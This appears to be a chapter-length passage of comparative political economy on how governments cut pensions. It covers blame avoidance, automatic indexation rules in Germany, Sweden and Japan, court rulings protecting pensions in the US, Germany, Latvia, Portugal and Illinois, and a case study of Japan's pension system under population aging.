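In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that politicians who want to cut spending have to avoid blame, because people who lose a benefit know it and remember who took it, while the taxpayers who save a little rarely notice. Pierson writes that politicians can hide the cut, divide the people who would resist it, or compensate some of them. Grandfathering divides opponents by separating retirees from the workers who will lose, and a long delay helps hide the cut.

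Ronald Reagan tried both a quick pension cut and a delayed one within two years. In May 1981 his administration proposed reducing the pension of Americans who retired at 62 from 80% of the full amount to 55%, starting the following January. The Senate passed a resolution against the idea by 96 votes to 0. In 1983 he signed a law that cut the pension for future retirees at 62 to 70%, with the first reductions 17 years away. The delay only partly explains why the second cut passed, since it was also smaller and both parties had accepted it.

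Blame avoidance explains why politicians design cuts as they do, but this explanation assumes that voters will punish them for taking money from retirees. Retirees' own votes, other voters' family ties to them, and the belief that retirees have earned their pensions could each produce that punishment.

### How current retirees do pay

Governments sometimes make current retirees pay by raising their pensions more slowly than wages. In the invented country, raising pensions 1.1 percentage points a year less than wages would save about 1 in the first year, 7.6 in the tenth and nearly 10 from the twentieth. These savings would come much sooner than savings from cutting only future pensions. New retirees would lose nothing at first, while 84-year-olds would have about 19% less than if their pensions had kept up with wages.

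Britain did this from 1980, and Germany has done a milder version since the early 2000s. When the number of retirees per contributor rises, a "sustainability factor" reduces the yearly pension increase. The German government's pension commission, Alterssicherungskommission (2026), reports that pensions in western Germany rose by 64% between 2000 and 2025, while prices rose by 61% and wages by 75%. Someone already retired there in 2000 therefore had slightly more purchasing power by 2025 but a pension about 6% lower relative to wages, a loss few people could have calculated from their payment slips.

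Official projections show the same kind of loss behind rising pensions. According to Presse Augsburg's *Bundeskabinett beschließt Rentenversicherungsbericht* (2026), the German government expects pensions to rise by more than 46% by 2040 without any reform. But the pension level, which is the pension after 45 years on average pay as a share of the average wage, would fall from 48% to 46.4%.

Sweden's rule, known as the brake, can reduce the payment itself. Each year officials compare the system's assets, mainly the estimated value of future contributions plus a reserve fund, with the pensions it has promised. If the ratio falls below one, they multiply the yearly adjustment by it. Pensions normally rise with average incomes, less about 1.6%. In 2010 incomes had risen by 0.3% and the ratio was 0.9826, so the adjustment was

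$$\frac{1.003 \times 0.9826}{1.016} = 0.970,$$

a cut of 3%. Pensions fell by another 4.3% in 2011 and by 2.7% in 2014. The brake applied to people born before 1938, who had kept their old formula, and it reduced the growth of workers' accounts as well.

No minister had to propose these cuts, and five parties had agreed to the rule, but retirees could see that their payments had fallen. Parliament softened the first cut by spreading the reserve fund's losses over three years, and the government lowered income tax for pensioners. Germany went further in 2009, an election year. When falling wages threatened to reduce pensions the following year, its parliament prohibited any such reduction. Japan's automatic adjustment also does not cut payments in cash terms. Automatic rules seem to work best politically when they only make pensions rise more slowly.

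Italy's government lost that advantage in December 2011, during the euro crisis, when it announced that pensions above about €1,400 a month would get no increase for two years. Elsa Fornero, the labour minister, cried as she presented the plan on television. The law also applied the contribution-based formula to all work from 2012, ending the exemption that older workers had received in 1995. Parliaments rarely withdraw protection from older workers, and it took a financial emergency for Italy's to do so.

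### Germany's dispute over the 2025 package

The German coalition of conservatives and Social Democrats suspended the sustainability factor in 2025 by extending a guarantee that the pension level would stay at 48% until 2031. A group of 18 young conservative members of parliament objected that pensions would then start from a higher base than under the old law, which they said would cost about €120 billion by 2040. The coalition had a majority of only 12, so the rebels could have defeated the bill. It passed on 5 December 2025 with 318 votes, two more than an absolute majority, and a few of the rebels voted against it.

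In return, the government set up the commission to plan pensions after 2031 and made Pascal Reddig, who led the young members, one of its deputy chairs. He and his colleagues achieved this through a narrow majority, without the support of a large young electorate.

If nothing changes, contributors would bear more of the burden than retirees. The commission projects that the contribution rate would rise from 18.6% of pay in 2026 to 21.1% in 2040, an increase of 13%, while pensions would fall by about 3% relative to wages. In its June 2026 report, it proposed shifting slightly more of the burden to retirees by raising the sustainability factor from 0.25 to 0.33. If the number of retirees per contributor rose by 2% in a year, this factor would lower the pension increase by about 0.66 percentage points instead of 0.5. A clause would still prevent any cut in cash terms.

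The commission unanimously rejected raising existing pensions only with prices, although that would have lowered contributions fairly quickly. It argued that the oldest retirees on low incomes, mostly women, would lose the most. It also warned that such a rule becomes expensive when prices rise faster than wages, as British governments found.

New retirees would get more protection than existing ones. From 2032 a tax-funded supplement would start their pensions at today's level, until a new compulsory savings scheme could take over. Grau, Rietenberg and colleagues (2026), a group of Green members of parliament, argue in *Entwicklung des Rentenniveaus nach den Vorschlägen der Alterssicherungskommission* that this guarantee lasts only for a retiree's first year. Someone who retired in 2027 would get smaller increases after 2031 and never receive the supplement, so two people with the same work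 record could draw different pensions. The commission answers that nobody would get less than under present law. Both claims can be true, because present law already lets the pension level fall.

The savings scheme favours the young. An average earner would get about €150 a month extra after 20 years of saving and more than €770 after 45, according to ZEW's *Pension Commission Presents Final Report* (2026). People nearing retirement would pay in from 2028 and get very little back, so the commission wanted the supplement.

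### The bill at the end of 2026

When the report appeared, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Bärbel Bas, then labour minister, promised to carry out its proposals in full, according to ntv's *Merz* (2026). By late November Bas's successor, Alexander Schweitzer, had a draft law. The table compares the commission's proposals with the government's plans, using the labour ministry's *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (BMAS, 2026) and vorwärts' *Rentenreform 2026* (2026).

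| | Commission, June 2026 | Government, early December 2026 | First people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pension age | Rises from 67 with life expectancy, by about six months a decade | Same | Born 1965 |
| Retirement two years early on a full pension, after 45 years' contributions | Abolish as soon as possible | Shorten to 18 months by 2035 and 12 by 2047 | Retiring from 2030 |
| Earliest retirement after 35 years' contributions | 64 instead of 63 | 64 from 2032 | Born 1968 |
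| Deduction for each month of early retirement | Leave at 0.3% | 0.4% | Retiring early from July 2028 |

The coalition fought hardest over the full pension after 45 years, which Germans call "retirement at 63". About 30% of new retirees have used it since 2015. The commission found that they are disproportionately male, healthy and well paid, and their average pension in 2025 was €1,677 a month. Schweitzer wanted to keep it but stop counting periods of unemployment and sickness, which would have excluded about 27% of those now entitled. Conservative politicians proposed limiting it to people on low pay, which would have excluded up to 90%, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Schweitzer wirbt für Renten-Kompromiss* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesarbeitsminister Schweitzer verteidigt Entwurf für Rentenreform* (2026) reports that the trade union Verdi credited its protests for Schweitzer's decision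 to keep most of the scheme.

At the start of December the two sides agreed on the slow reduction shown in the table, according to government sources cited in Rzepka and Schmiese's *Koalition will "Rente mit 63" schrittweise einschränken*. It would take full effect only for people now in their mid-forties. The commission had meant the savings on early retirement to offset the cost of the new scheme. In Berliner Zeitung's *Bericht*, Joachim Ragnitz of the economic research institute ifo called the delay a slap in the face of the young, who would pay for their own savings and for the privileges of new retirees. The *Bericht* also reports that the coalition had not yet agreed on the whole package. The cabinet could approve a bill on 9 or 16 December, after which parliament can still change it.

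## Court rulings: pensions as a legal right

Most laws that spare current retirees are ordinary statutes, which a later majority can repeal. A court can stop that majority only if a constitution or treaty that ranks above the statute gives pensioners a right. Judges have drawn on four ideas. A pension may be property, which the state can't take without good reason. Retirees who planned their lives around a rule may have legitimate expectations, so the state owes them notice or compensation if it changes the rule. The principle of equality requires a government to share sacrifices fairly, and proportionality requires that a cut serve a proper purpose and take no more than that purpose needs.

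### Flemming v. Nestor

Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913. He and his employers paid Social Security taxes from December 1936 to January 1955, and that November he qualified for a pension of $55.60 a month. In July 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal and not a ground for deportation. A 1954 law ended Social Security payments to people deported on certain grounds, including his, so his pension stopped. His wife stayed in the United States and continued to receive her payments.

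A district court ruled that the government had deprived Nestor of an accrued property right. In 1960 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling, five to four. Justice Harlan wrote for the majority that a worker's Social Security benefits differ from a private annuity because they don't depend on how much tax he paid. He said that treating benefits as property would take away the "flexibility and boldness" the programme needed, and that Congress had reserved the power to amend or repeal any part of the 1935 Act. Congress would violate the Constitution only if it drew a "patently arbitrary" distinction with no rational justification.

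The majority justified the law by saying that deported pensioners would not spend their benefits in the American economy. Harlan added that it did not matter whether Congress had this reason in mind. Justice Brennan's dissent showed that the reason fit the law poorly. Congress had considered paying only people who lived in the United States and had rejected the idea. The law instead ended benefits for people deported on the 14 of 18 grounds that involved blameworthy conduct, so someone deported for becoming destitute soon after arriving kept his pension.

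Justice Black, also dissenting, wrote that people who pay premiums "usually think they are paying for insurance". He accepted that Congress could close the programme to new members and stop adding to its obligations, but thought it had to honour what contributors had already been led to expect.

The Social Security Administration, in *Other Legal Rulings*, treats the case as settling that paying the taxes does not create a contractual right. The court thus rejected the legal right that Roosevelt had wanted contributions to create. Congress has made little use of its resulting freedom to change benefits. Its 1983 reform went furthest against people who had already retired.

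### Property with limits in Germany

On 28 February 1980 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that pensions from the contributory state scheme, and the rights that workers are still building up, count as property under the constitution. The case was about how pension rights are divided in a divorce. Since 1977 family courts had split equally the rights that a couple earned during their marriage. If a husband had earned a pension of 1,000 marks a month and his wife 200, the family court moved 400 to her account, so that each had 600. Some husbands objected that this took their property.

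The court agreed that it was their property but upheld the division, because the constitution also protects marriage and the wife's share in what the couple had earned. It ordered parliament to add rules for hardship cases, as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Ergänzung von Regelungen über den Versorgungsausgleich* (1986) recounts. If the wife in the example died before she drew a pension, the husband would still have only 600 marks, and nobody would receive the other 400. Parliament passed a hardship law in February 1983.

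The court set out a general test in July 1985, and HVBG's *Zur Voraussetzung des Eigentumsschutzes (Art. 14 Abs. 1 Satz 1 GG)* (1985), a bulletin from the federation of accident insurers, printed the headnotes. A social insurance claim is constitutionally protected property if it belongs to one person for his own benefit, rests on substantial contributions of his own and helps to secure his livelihood. Means-tested welfare fails the test because its recipients have not paid for it.

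Although pensions are protected as property, the 1980 ruling lets parliament reduce them to keep the system working or to adapt it to economic change, as long as the reduction is proportionate. In 2000 the government raised pensions with prices instead of wages, and some retirees sued. The Federal Social Court found no breach of the property guarantee, according to HVBG's *Anpassungs der UV-Renten etc. zum 1.7.2000 verfassungsgemäß* (2003). The Constitutional Court has since avoided deciding whether yearly increases are property. Germany has therefore been able to cut pensions relative to wages for two decades without losing a major case over it.

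Germany gave ethnic Germans who moved there from eastern Europe pension credits for their work abroad, and in 1996 parliament cut these credits by 40%. In 2006 the court held that the credits were not property, because the workers had paid nothing for them into the German system. It still required a transitional payment for people who had been close to retirement when the law changed, because they had relied on the old rule and had no time to adjust. Their legitimate expectations gave them some protection, though much less than contributions would have.

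### Emergency cuts in Latvia

Latvia's economy shrank by almost a fifth in the first half of 2009, and the government had to cut 500 million lats from its budget to qualify for loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). On 16 June parliament cut every old-age pension by 10%, or by 70% for pensioners who worked. The cuts began two weeks later and were due to last until the end of 2012. The Constitutional Court of Latvia's *Judgment* (2009) struck down both cuts on 21 December.

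The judges agreed that the constitution gives everyone a right to social security in old age without fixing an amount, that balancing the pension budget was a legitimate aim, and that the cuts helped to do so. But they found the cuts disproportionate because parliament had not seriously considered anything gentler. The welfare ministry admitted that it had had no time to look at alternatives. The 10% cut applied to even the smallest pensions, so some people might have needed welfare to make up the loss. The 70% cut for pensioners with jobs could cost them more than they earned. Someone with a pension of 200 lats and a part-time job paying 100 would have lost 140.

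The court also found a breach of legitimate expectations. Once the state has granted a pension, its holder can rely on receiving that amount. An emergency can justify a temporary cut like this one, but the state must give people a reasonable transition and pay the money back later. Working pensioners had about two weeks to decide whether to give up their jobs, although labour law required a month's notice to resign.

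The government had argued that its lenders demanded the cuts. The judges found no evidence of this, and held that ministers could not in any case sign away a constitutional right in a loan agreement that parliament had not approved. They also pointed out that the pension budget was in trouble partly because parliament had added a parental benefit in 2008 without raising contributions. One year of that benefit cost about as much as the pension cuts were meant to save in 2009.

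DW's *No pension cuts* (2009) reported that the ruling on Latvia's pensions had cast doubt on the €7.5 billion bailout, but the government could afford to comply. The U.S. Embassy in Riga's *Latvia* (2009), a diplomatic cable, put the cost at around 0.9% of GDP in 2010, which matched the room the government already had under its deficit target. The judges gave the government until March 2010 to restore full pensions and until July 2015 to repay what it had withheld, because paying everything at once could have endangered the pensions themselves. Latvia restored the pensions and repaid the money. However, it gave no yearly increases until 2013 and then began raising the pension age from 62 to 65, so retirees gradually lost purchasing power and workers lost three years of pension.

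### Portugal and the Strasbourg court

Portugal borrowed from the European Union and the IMF in 2011, and its Constitutional Court then ruled on a series of pension cuts.

| Ruling | Measure | Main ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | No holiday or Christmas payment for public employees and pensioners above a certain income, 2012–14 | Equality | Unconstitutional, but the cut stood for 2012 |
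| April 2013 | Loss of 90% of the holiday payment for pensioners above a certain income | Equality | Unconstitutional |
| April 2013 | Temporary levy on pensions above €1,350 a month | Proportionality | Upheld |
| December 2013 | Permanent 10% cut in former public employees' pensions above €600 a month | Legitimate expectations | Unconstitutional |

The holiday and Christmas payments were the thirteenth and fourteenth instalments of a yearly salary or pension. The court based its ruling on equality because private-sector workers kept theirs, so public employees and pensioners were bearing more than their share of a national debt. Portugal had closed the public employees' scheme to new members in 2006, so it had fewer and fewer contributors. In the unanimous December judgment, the judges reasoned that the state had chosen to close the scheme and so could not make its remaining members alone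 pay for the shortfall.

The government sought the savings in other ways. After the April ruling it raised the pension age to 66, and after the December ruling it extended the temporary levy to pensions above €1,000. The court accepted the wider levy in 2014 because it was temporary, then rejected a permanent one a few weeks later.

Two pensioners challenged Portugal's 2012 cut, which the country's Constitutional Court had let stand for that year, at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In October 2013, in *Da Conceição Mateus and Santos Januário v. Portugal*, the judges dismissed their complaints as manifestly ill-founded. A pension can count as a possession under the European Convention on Human Rights, but governments have wide discretion over economic policy, and the cut was temporary and did not reduce the ordinary monthly pension. The judges added that the existence of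 other ways to save money did not make the cut unjustified. Latvia's court, by contrast, had struck down a law largely because parliament never examined the alternatives.

The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter when someone loses an entire pension. In *Ásmundsson v. Iceland*, which the Constitutional Court of Latvia cites, a former seaman won his case after a rule change took away his whole disability pension while most members of the scheme lost nothing. But European human rights law offers very little protection to 47 million pensioners who each lose a few per cent.

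### The Illinois pension clause

The Illinois constitution of 1970 makes membership of a public employees' pension scheme "an enforceable contractual relationship, the benefits of which shall not be diminished or impaired". The Illinois Supreme Court's *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015) explains how the clause came about. For decades the legislature had paid less into the schemes than its own laws required. Delegates to the constitutional convention copied the wording from New York, where the legislature had then funded its pensions properly. They hoped for the same result, but the main state schemes held about 42% of the money they needed just before the clause took effect and 41% in 2013.

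In December 2013, with the shortfall approaching $100 billion, the legislature passed a law to reduce it by $21.4 billion. People under 46 would have to wait up to five more years for a pension, and a new formula would replace the fixed yearly increase of 3%. The law also cancelled between one and five yearly increases, depending on a member's age. A state employee with 30 years' service and final average pay of $1,800 a month could expect a pension of about $900 a month. Losing five increases would leave every later payment about 14% lower.

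The court unanimously struck down the whole law in May 2015. It held that the clause protects an employee's benefits from the first day of work, with no exception for a financial emergency. The state had argued that a government's power to act for the public good overrides any contract. The judges replied that courts should be especially suspicious when a state tries to escape its own debts, and quoted the federal Supreme Court's remark that a government "can always find a use for extra money". They thought the crisis was foreseeable and largely caused by the legislature. Legislators had let a temporary income tax increase lapse while they were debating the pension cuts.

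In *Pension Protection in the Illinois Supreme Court*, Skeel (2015) was surprised by the breadth of the ruling, which suggested that the state could never reduce the pensions of current or retired employees, however bad its finances. Lawmakers had hoped the judges would at least indicate what kind of reform they would accept, but the opinion did not, according to WTTW's *IL Supreme Court Unanimously Rules Pension Reform Law Unconstitutional*. In 2016 the court rejected cuts to Chicago's pensions as well. The legislature raised the income tax in 2017. It also kept the lower pensions it had introduced for employees who joined from January 2011. The pension clause protects these employees only at that lower level, so two people who do the same job but started a month apart can have very different pensions.

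### Law without public support

Illinois is the best evidence that law can protect pensions by itself. Public employees are a minority of voters and the pension cuts had support from both parties, but judges blocked the cuts. However, public employees also have unions that can sue and campaign, and the legislature did not try to amend the state constitution's pension clause.

In the other cases, the influence of the law is harder to separate from that of public opinion. The Baltic Course, a regional news site, reported that Latvia's court had received 9,000 petitions against the cuts by the end of July 2009 and had asked people to stop sending them. Nestor, who lost, was a former Communist whom the government had just deported, and few Americans at the time would have defended him. These results fit the law, but judges who shared the public's sympathies would probably have ruled the same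 way. Judges also have interests of their own. Two of the precedents in the Illinois ruling, from 1935 and 2004, had protected judges' pay. The Illinois legislature left the judges' pension scheme out of its 2013 law, although that scheme was one of the worst funded.

Social Security shows that a pension can last without being a constitutional right. Congress has been free to cut it since the Nestor ruling in 1960, yet the programme has outlasted many pensions with better legal protection. Newspapers barely noticed the ruling, and many Americans probably still believe that their taxes bought them a right to a pension. If so, the belief has protected them even though the courts don't recognise that right.

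Legal protection also covers only people who have already joined. None of these courts would have stopped a legislature from closing a scheme to newcomers, and Illinois came close to doing so when it gave new employees much less generous terms. The state would still owe pensions to existing members until the last one died, so a majority that wanted to end the scheme would have to wait several decades.

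Even people who have already retired can lose part of their pensions if a higher law overrides the protection. Michigan's constitution protects public pensions much as Illinois's does, but after Detroit filed for bankruptcy in 2013, a judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut them. Retired office and maintenance workers lost 4.5% of their pensions and all their future cost-of-living increases. They would have lost far more without several hundred million dollars from the state and private foundations. Illinois can't cut its pensions this way because American states can't file for bankruptcy.

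Voters can also change the constitution. Arizona's has a clause like Illinois's, and in 2014 the state supreme court used it to stop a less generous formula from being applied to a retired judge's yearly pension increases. Two years later, about 70% of voters approved an amendment that replaced the yearly increases of retired police officers and firefighters with smaller ones linked to prices. Their unions had negotiated the change and campaigned for it.

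## A country study: Japan's pensions under extreme aging

Japan is the oldest of the large democracies. In September 2026, 36.24 million people there were 65 or over, according to Jiji Press' *Proportion of Elderly Population in Japan Hits Record High near 30 Pct* (2026). That is 29.6% of the population, compared with 25.6% in Italy and 24.2% in Germany. Japan's share should reach 34.8% in 2040. The country has about 55 people over 65 for every 100 of working age.

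Many Japanese commentators believe that old voters already run the country, and call this "silver democracy". The Diplomat's *The Risks of Japan's Aging Democracy* (2024) describes a version much like Vlandas's, in which spending on the old takes money from education and research. *The Aging Democracy* raises the concern that an older electorate could become a "tyranny of the majority". If old voters protect their pensions, the effect should be easiest to see in Japan.

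### Voters close to pension age

The median age of voters in the 2021 lower house election was 59, ten years above the median for the whole population, according to East Asia Forum (2023). A 59-year-old has six years of contributions left before a pension at 65. In Browning's model, such a voter should want a larger pension and higher contributions to pay for it.

The table shows percentage turnout by age in a sample of 188 polling districts, from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国政選挙における年齢別の投票率の状況*.

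| Age | Upper house, 2022 | Lower house, 2024 | Upper house, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 31 | 31 | 43 |
| 25–29 | 37 | 38 | 52 |
| 35–39 | 46 | 47 | 57 |
| 50–54 | 55 | 57 | 62 |
| 65–69 | 67 | 70 | 70 |
| 75–79 | 64 | 69 | 67 |
| 80 and over | 43 | 49 | 46 |
| All voters | 52 | 54 | 59 |

The turnout gap between people in their late twenties and those in their late sixties shrank from 32 points in 2024 to 18 in 2025. By a rough calculation, over-65s cast about 40% of the votes in 2024 and 36% in 2025, barely more than their share of adults. Low turnout among people over 80 offsets most of the effect of higher turnout among those in their late sixties and seventies.

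Turnout in the February 2026 lower house election was 56.25%, according to International IDEA's *Voter Turnout*. In Tokyo, it ranged from 40% among people aged 21 to 24 to 71% among those aged 65 to 69, and it was higher than in 2024 in every age group under 75, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Election Commission's *令和８年２月８日執行衆議院議員選挙 調査結果の概要*.

### Two tiers and a capped contribution

Everyone of working age in Japan belongs to the National Pension, which pays a flat basic pension, currently ¥70,608 a month (about $450) after 40 years of contributions. Company employees and civil servants also belong to Employees' Pension Insurance, which pays a second pension based on their earnings. The self-employed, students and many part-time workers belong only to the National Pension and pay a flat contribution of ¥17,920 a month. Taxes cover half the cost of the basic pension.

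The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Outline of 2024 Actuarial Valuation, Reform Options, and Pension Distribution Projections* explains how the system worked before 2004. Every five years, officials calculated what contributions would keep pensions at their existing level, and parliament changed the law. The population kept ageing faster than officials expected, so each forecast of future contributions was higher than the last, and young people feared that the increases would never end.

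The 2004 reform reversed this procedure. It scheduled employees' contributions to rise by 0.354 percentage points a year until they reached 18.3% of pay in 2017, with employers paying half, and froze the rate there. It also raised the state's share of the basic pension from a third to a half and allowed the reserve to run down over about a century, until it equals one year's spending. In the formula $c = (R/W) \times (p/w)$, Japan has fixed $c$, so as retirees per worker increase, the average pension must fall relative to the average wage, except to the extent that taxes and the reserve cover the gap.

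Japan reduces the value of pensions through "modified indexation", known in Japan as the macroeconomic slide. Each year the government sets the pension increase at the growth of prices or wages minus a percentage that reflects the falling number of contributors and rising life expectancy. The slide continues until officials project that the system will balance for a century. Unlike the American and Italian reforms, the Japanese law applies to all current retirees.

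### The 2026 increase, step by step

The ministry's notice of the latest increase, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *令和８年度の年金額改定についてお知らせします* (2026), gives every figure in the calculation. Prices rose by 3.2% in 2025. Real wages had fallen by an average of 1.1% a year over the three years to March 2025, so the wage figure used for pensions was

$$3.2 - 1.1 = 2.1\%.$$

When wages grow more slowly than prices, the law uses wages, so that pensions do not outgrow the pay of the people who fund them. For the slide, officials add the change in the number of people insured, which was +0.1%, to a fixed deduction of 0.3% for longer lives. The result is −0.2%, and the basic pension therefore rose by

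$$2.1 - 0.2 = 1.9\%.$$

A full basic pension rose from ¥69,308 to ¥70,608 a month. It would have needed to reach about ¥71,500 to keep up with prices, so a retiree lost roughly ¥900 a month in purchasing power. Jiji Press' *Japan to Raise Basic Pension Benefits by 1.9 Pct in FY 2026* (2026) attributes the shortfall to the measure that stabilises pension finances, but that measure accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.3 percentage points by which the increase fell short of inflation. The rest came from falling real wages.

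### Low inflation and the slide

The slide did not operate for its first decade. When prices fell around 2000, the government kept pensions unchanged for three years instead of cutting them to match. Under the 2004 law, the slide could not begin until this overpayment was gone. Inflation was expected to remove it, but prices did not rise enough. In 2012 parliament decided to remove the excess, by then about 2.5%, in three steps from October 2013, and the slide first operated in April 2015.

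The slide also cannot reduce a pension in cash terms. If prices and wages both rise by 0.3% and the slide calls for a deduction of 0.9%, the pension stays where it is and 0.6 points of the cut go unused. A 2016 law lets the government carry the unused part forward to a year with higher inflation. Even so, the slide has operated in only seven of the 22 years since the reform (2015, 2019, 2020 and every year from 2023), and its deductions total about 3%.

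The delay was expensive. In 2004 the government's model pension for a couple was 59.3% of the average take-home pay of a working man, and officials expected the slide to lower it to about 50% by 2023. Instead, it was 61.2% in 2024. While wages were falling, the rules had cut the basic pension by less than wages fell, so it rose relative to wages.

Inflation changed this within a few years. The table shows each April's increase in the basic pension for people aged 68 and over. The price figures are for the previous calendar year.

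| Fiscal year | Prices, % | Wage figure, % | Slide, points | Rise in pension, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.5 | 2.8 | −0.6 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 3.1 | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 2.3 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 3.2 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.9 |

The deduction for 2023 includes 0.3 points carried over from the two years before. Over the four years, prices rose by about 12% and pensions by just under 9%, so retirees lost around 3% in purchasing power. About half of this loss came from the slide and half from the rule that ties pensions to wages when wages lag behind prices. Britain's triple lock would have prevented the loss.

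### The 2024 projection

Officials repeat the hundred-year projection at least every five years. In 2024 the model couple's pension was ¥226,000 a month, made up of ¥134,000 in basic pensions for two people and ¥92,000 from the husband's earnings-related pension. The model assumes that the husband worked for 40 years on average pay and the wife was his dependant throughout, so many real households get less. The next table shows the couple's pension as a percentage of average take-home pay once the slide has finished.

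| Case | Yearly economic growth from 2034, % | Total | Basic part | Earnings-related part | Slide ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2024 | | 61.2 | 36.2 | 25.0 | |
| High growth | 1.6 | 56.9 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 2039 |
| Move to steady growth | 1.1 | 57.6 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 2037 |
| Past 30 years continue | −0.1 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 24.9 | 2057 |

In a fourth case, with no growth per head, the National Pension's reserve runs out in 2059. Contributions and taxes alone would then pay for a pension of only 33% to 37%.

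Almost all of the cut falls on the basic pension. If the economy performs as it has for the past thirty years, that pension loses about 30% of its value relative to wages, and its purchasing power for a couple falls from ¥134,000 to ¥107,000 a month. The employees' scheme has more money and reaches balance within a year or two, while cuts to the basic pension continue for another three decades. The basic pension is also the part that redistributes income, because everybody gets the same amount whatever they paid. People who earned little, or who never had an employee's pension, therefore lose the largest share of their income.

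These figures are much better than those of 2019, when the nearest equivalent to the slow-growth case ended at 44.5%. More women and older people had joined the workforce than officials expected, and the reserve had grown to ¥291 trillion instead of the projected ¥221 trillion. In *Evaluation of the 2024 Actuarial Valuation*, the economist Wataru Suzuki estimates that gains like these explain only about 60% of the improvement. He attributes the rest to generous assumptions about investment returns, immigration and the contributions that immigrants will pay. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect the slide to run on schedule until 2057, which seems a reasonable doubt given its first twenty years.

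Another risk is that birth rates stay below the projection, which assumes 1.36 children per woman in the long run. The figure for 2024 was 1.15. With a long-run rate of 1.13, the ratio in the slow-growth case would end at 46.8%, below the 50% that the law treats as a minimum. But the government has to review pensions only when it expects the ratio to fall below 50% within five years, and it expects about 60% for 2029.

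### Work and poverty after 65

More than half of Japanese people aged 65 to 69 have jobs, twice the OECD average. *Japan's Senior Cohort Approaches 30% of Total Population* (2026) puts the employment rate at 54.5% for that group, 36.2% for people aged 70 to 74 and 12.6% for those over 75. Pensions provide about 60% of the income of elderly households and earnings provide a quarter, but about 40% of these households have no income other than their pension.

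This work makes the pension cuts smaller. The slide depends on the number of people insured, which has been rising slightly even as the population shrinks, so the deduction in 2026 was only 0.2 points. If the insured population had fallen by 1% that year, the deduction would have been 1.3 points.

Some older people work because they like it or because employers need them, and others because their pensions are too small. Men who turned 65 in 2024 after mainly self-employed or similar careers get an average of ¥63,513 a month at 2026 rates, and women get ¥61,771. Men who were mainly employees get ¥176,793. A full basic pension is only about two-thirds of the 2021 official poverty line for a single person, ¥1.27 million a year. About a fifth of Japanese people over 65 have less than half the median income, the usual international measure of poverty, compared with roughly one in seven across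 the OECD. More than half of the households on public assistance are elderly. Having many older voters has evidently not secured a decent income for all old people.

### The 2025 reform

The government submitted its response to the 2024 projection on 16 May 2025 and parliament passed it on 13 June, according to Bae (2026), in *The 2025 Reform of Japan’s Pension System*. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Outline of the Act Partially Amending the National Pension Act* sets out its main measures:

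- Part-time workers at small firms will join the employees' scheme in stages between 2027 and 2035, which brings in contributions and gives them an earnings-related pension.
- Since April 2026, older employees can earn more before they lose part of their pension. The limit on pay and employees' pension combined rose from ¥510,000 to ¥650,000 a month.
- The highest monthly pay on which employees contribute will rise from ¥650,000 to ¥750,000 by 2029.
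- Childless widows and widowers under 60 will normally get a survivor's pension for five years, with extensions for some. Men under 60 become eligible for the first time, while many women lose a lifelong pension.

The most contentious measure was to end the slide for both tiers on the same date, with the employees' fund carrying more of the cost of the basic pension. The basic pension would stop falling sooner, but earnings-related pensions would fall for longer. Critics called this a raid on employees' savings, and the government, facing an upper house election in July, left it out of its bill.

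The largest opposition party and the two governing parties agreed to restore a version of the provision, and the lower house passed it on 30 May, as The Star's *Japan's House of Representatives passes Pension Reform Bill* (2025) reports. The bill requires the government to legislate for a common end date if the next projection, due in 2029, still shows the basic pension falling well behind, and to reduce the loss for anyone whose total pension would drop. Parliament has thus agreed on the direction but left a later parliament to decide who pays. During the debate, Keishi Abe of the Japan Innovation Party complained that "raising the basic pension" was far too flattering a description of the measure, according to Todaii. The slide on earnings-related pensions continues at a third of the normal rate.

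### Who controls the pension budget

The evidence for silver democracy is strongest in the years when prices were falling. Politicians refused to cut pensions around 2000, took more than a decade to correct the overpayment, and still don't let the slide lower a pension in nominal terms. As a result, today's retirees kept pensions that were more generous relative to wages than the 2004 law intended. To cover the cost, people now in their early thirties will retire around 2057 on a much smaller basic pension.

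But older voters also accepted losses that a self-interested majority should have refused. Parliament capped contributions in 2004, when the electorate was already among the oldest in the world, and later electorates have kept the cap. Pensions fell in cash terms in 2013, when the government began removing the overpayment. Thousands of retirees sued, and in December 2023 the Supreme Court held that the cut was constitutional. The governing Liberal Democrats still won the elections of 2014 and 2017, although before the second they had passed a law that opponents called the "pension cut bill". The pension scandal that hurt them most, in 2007, involved some 50 million contribution records that the state could not match to their owners. It helped the opposition take the upper house, which suggests that voters care a great deal about getting credit for what they paid.

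Recent elections have centered on what workers pay. In July 2025 the Democratic Party for the People and the nationalist Sanseito gained the most, and both drew heavily on voters under 40 (The Diplomat, 2025). The Democratic Party for the People campaigned on higher take-home pay. The Japan Innovation Party promised to cut social insurance contributions by about ¥60,000 a year per person, mainly through savings on health care, and joined the Liberal Democrats in government that October. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrats won 316 of 465 seats under Sanae Takaichi, whose approval rating was very high among young people.

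These parties mostly left pensions alone. The pension contribution is capped and has not risen since 2017, so the pressure on take-home pay comes from health insurance and long-term care contributions, which have no similar cap. Spending on pensions, medical care and elderly care reached ¥138.3 trillion in fiscal 2024, according to Jiji Press' *Japan FY ’24 Social Security Benefits Up 2 Pct* (2026), and pensions were only about two-fifths of it. The cap may have protected pensions from younger voters by shifting the argument to health and long-term care.

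The same rough calculation as for Italy, applied to the OECD's projections, implies that Japan's pension spending per older person will fall by about 30% by 2050, relative to output per person of working age. The cut is slow, as in the cross-country regressions, and old voters seem to have done more to delay and hide it than to prevent it.

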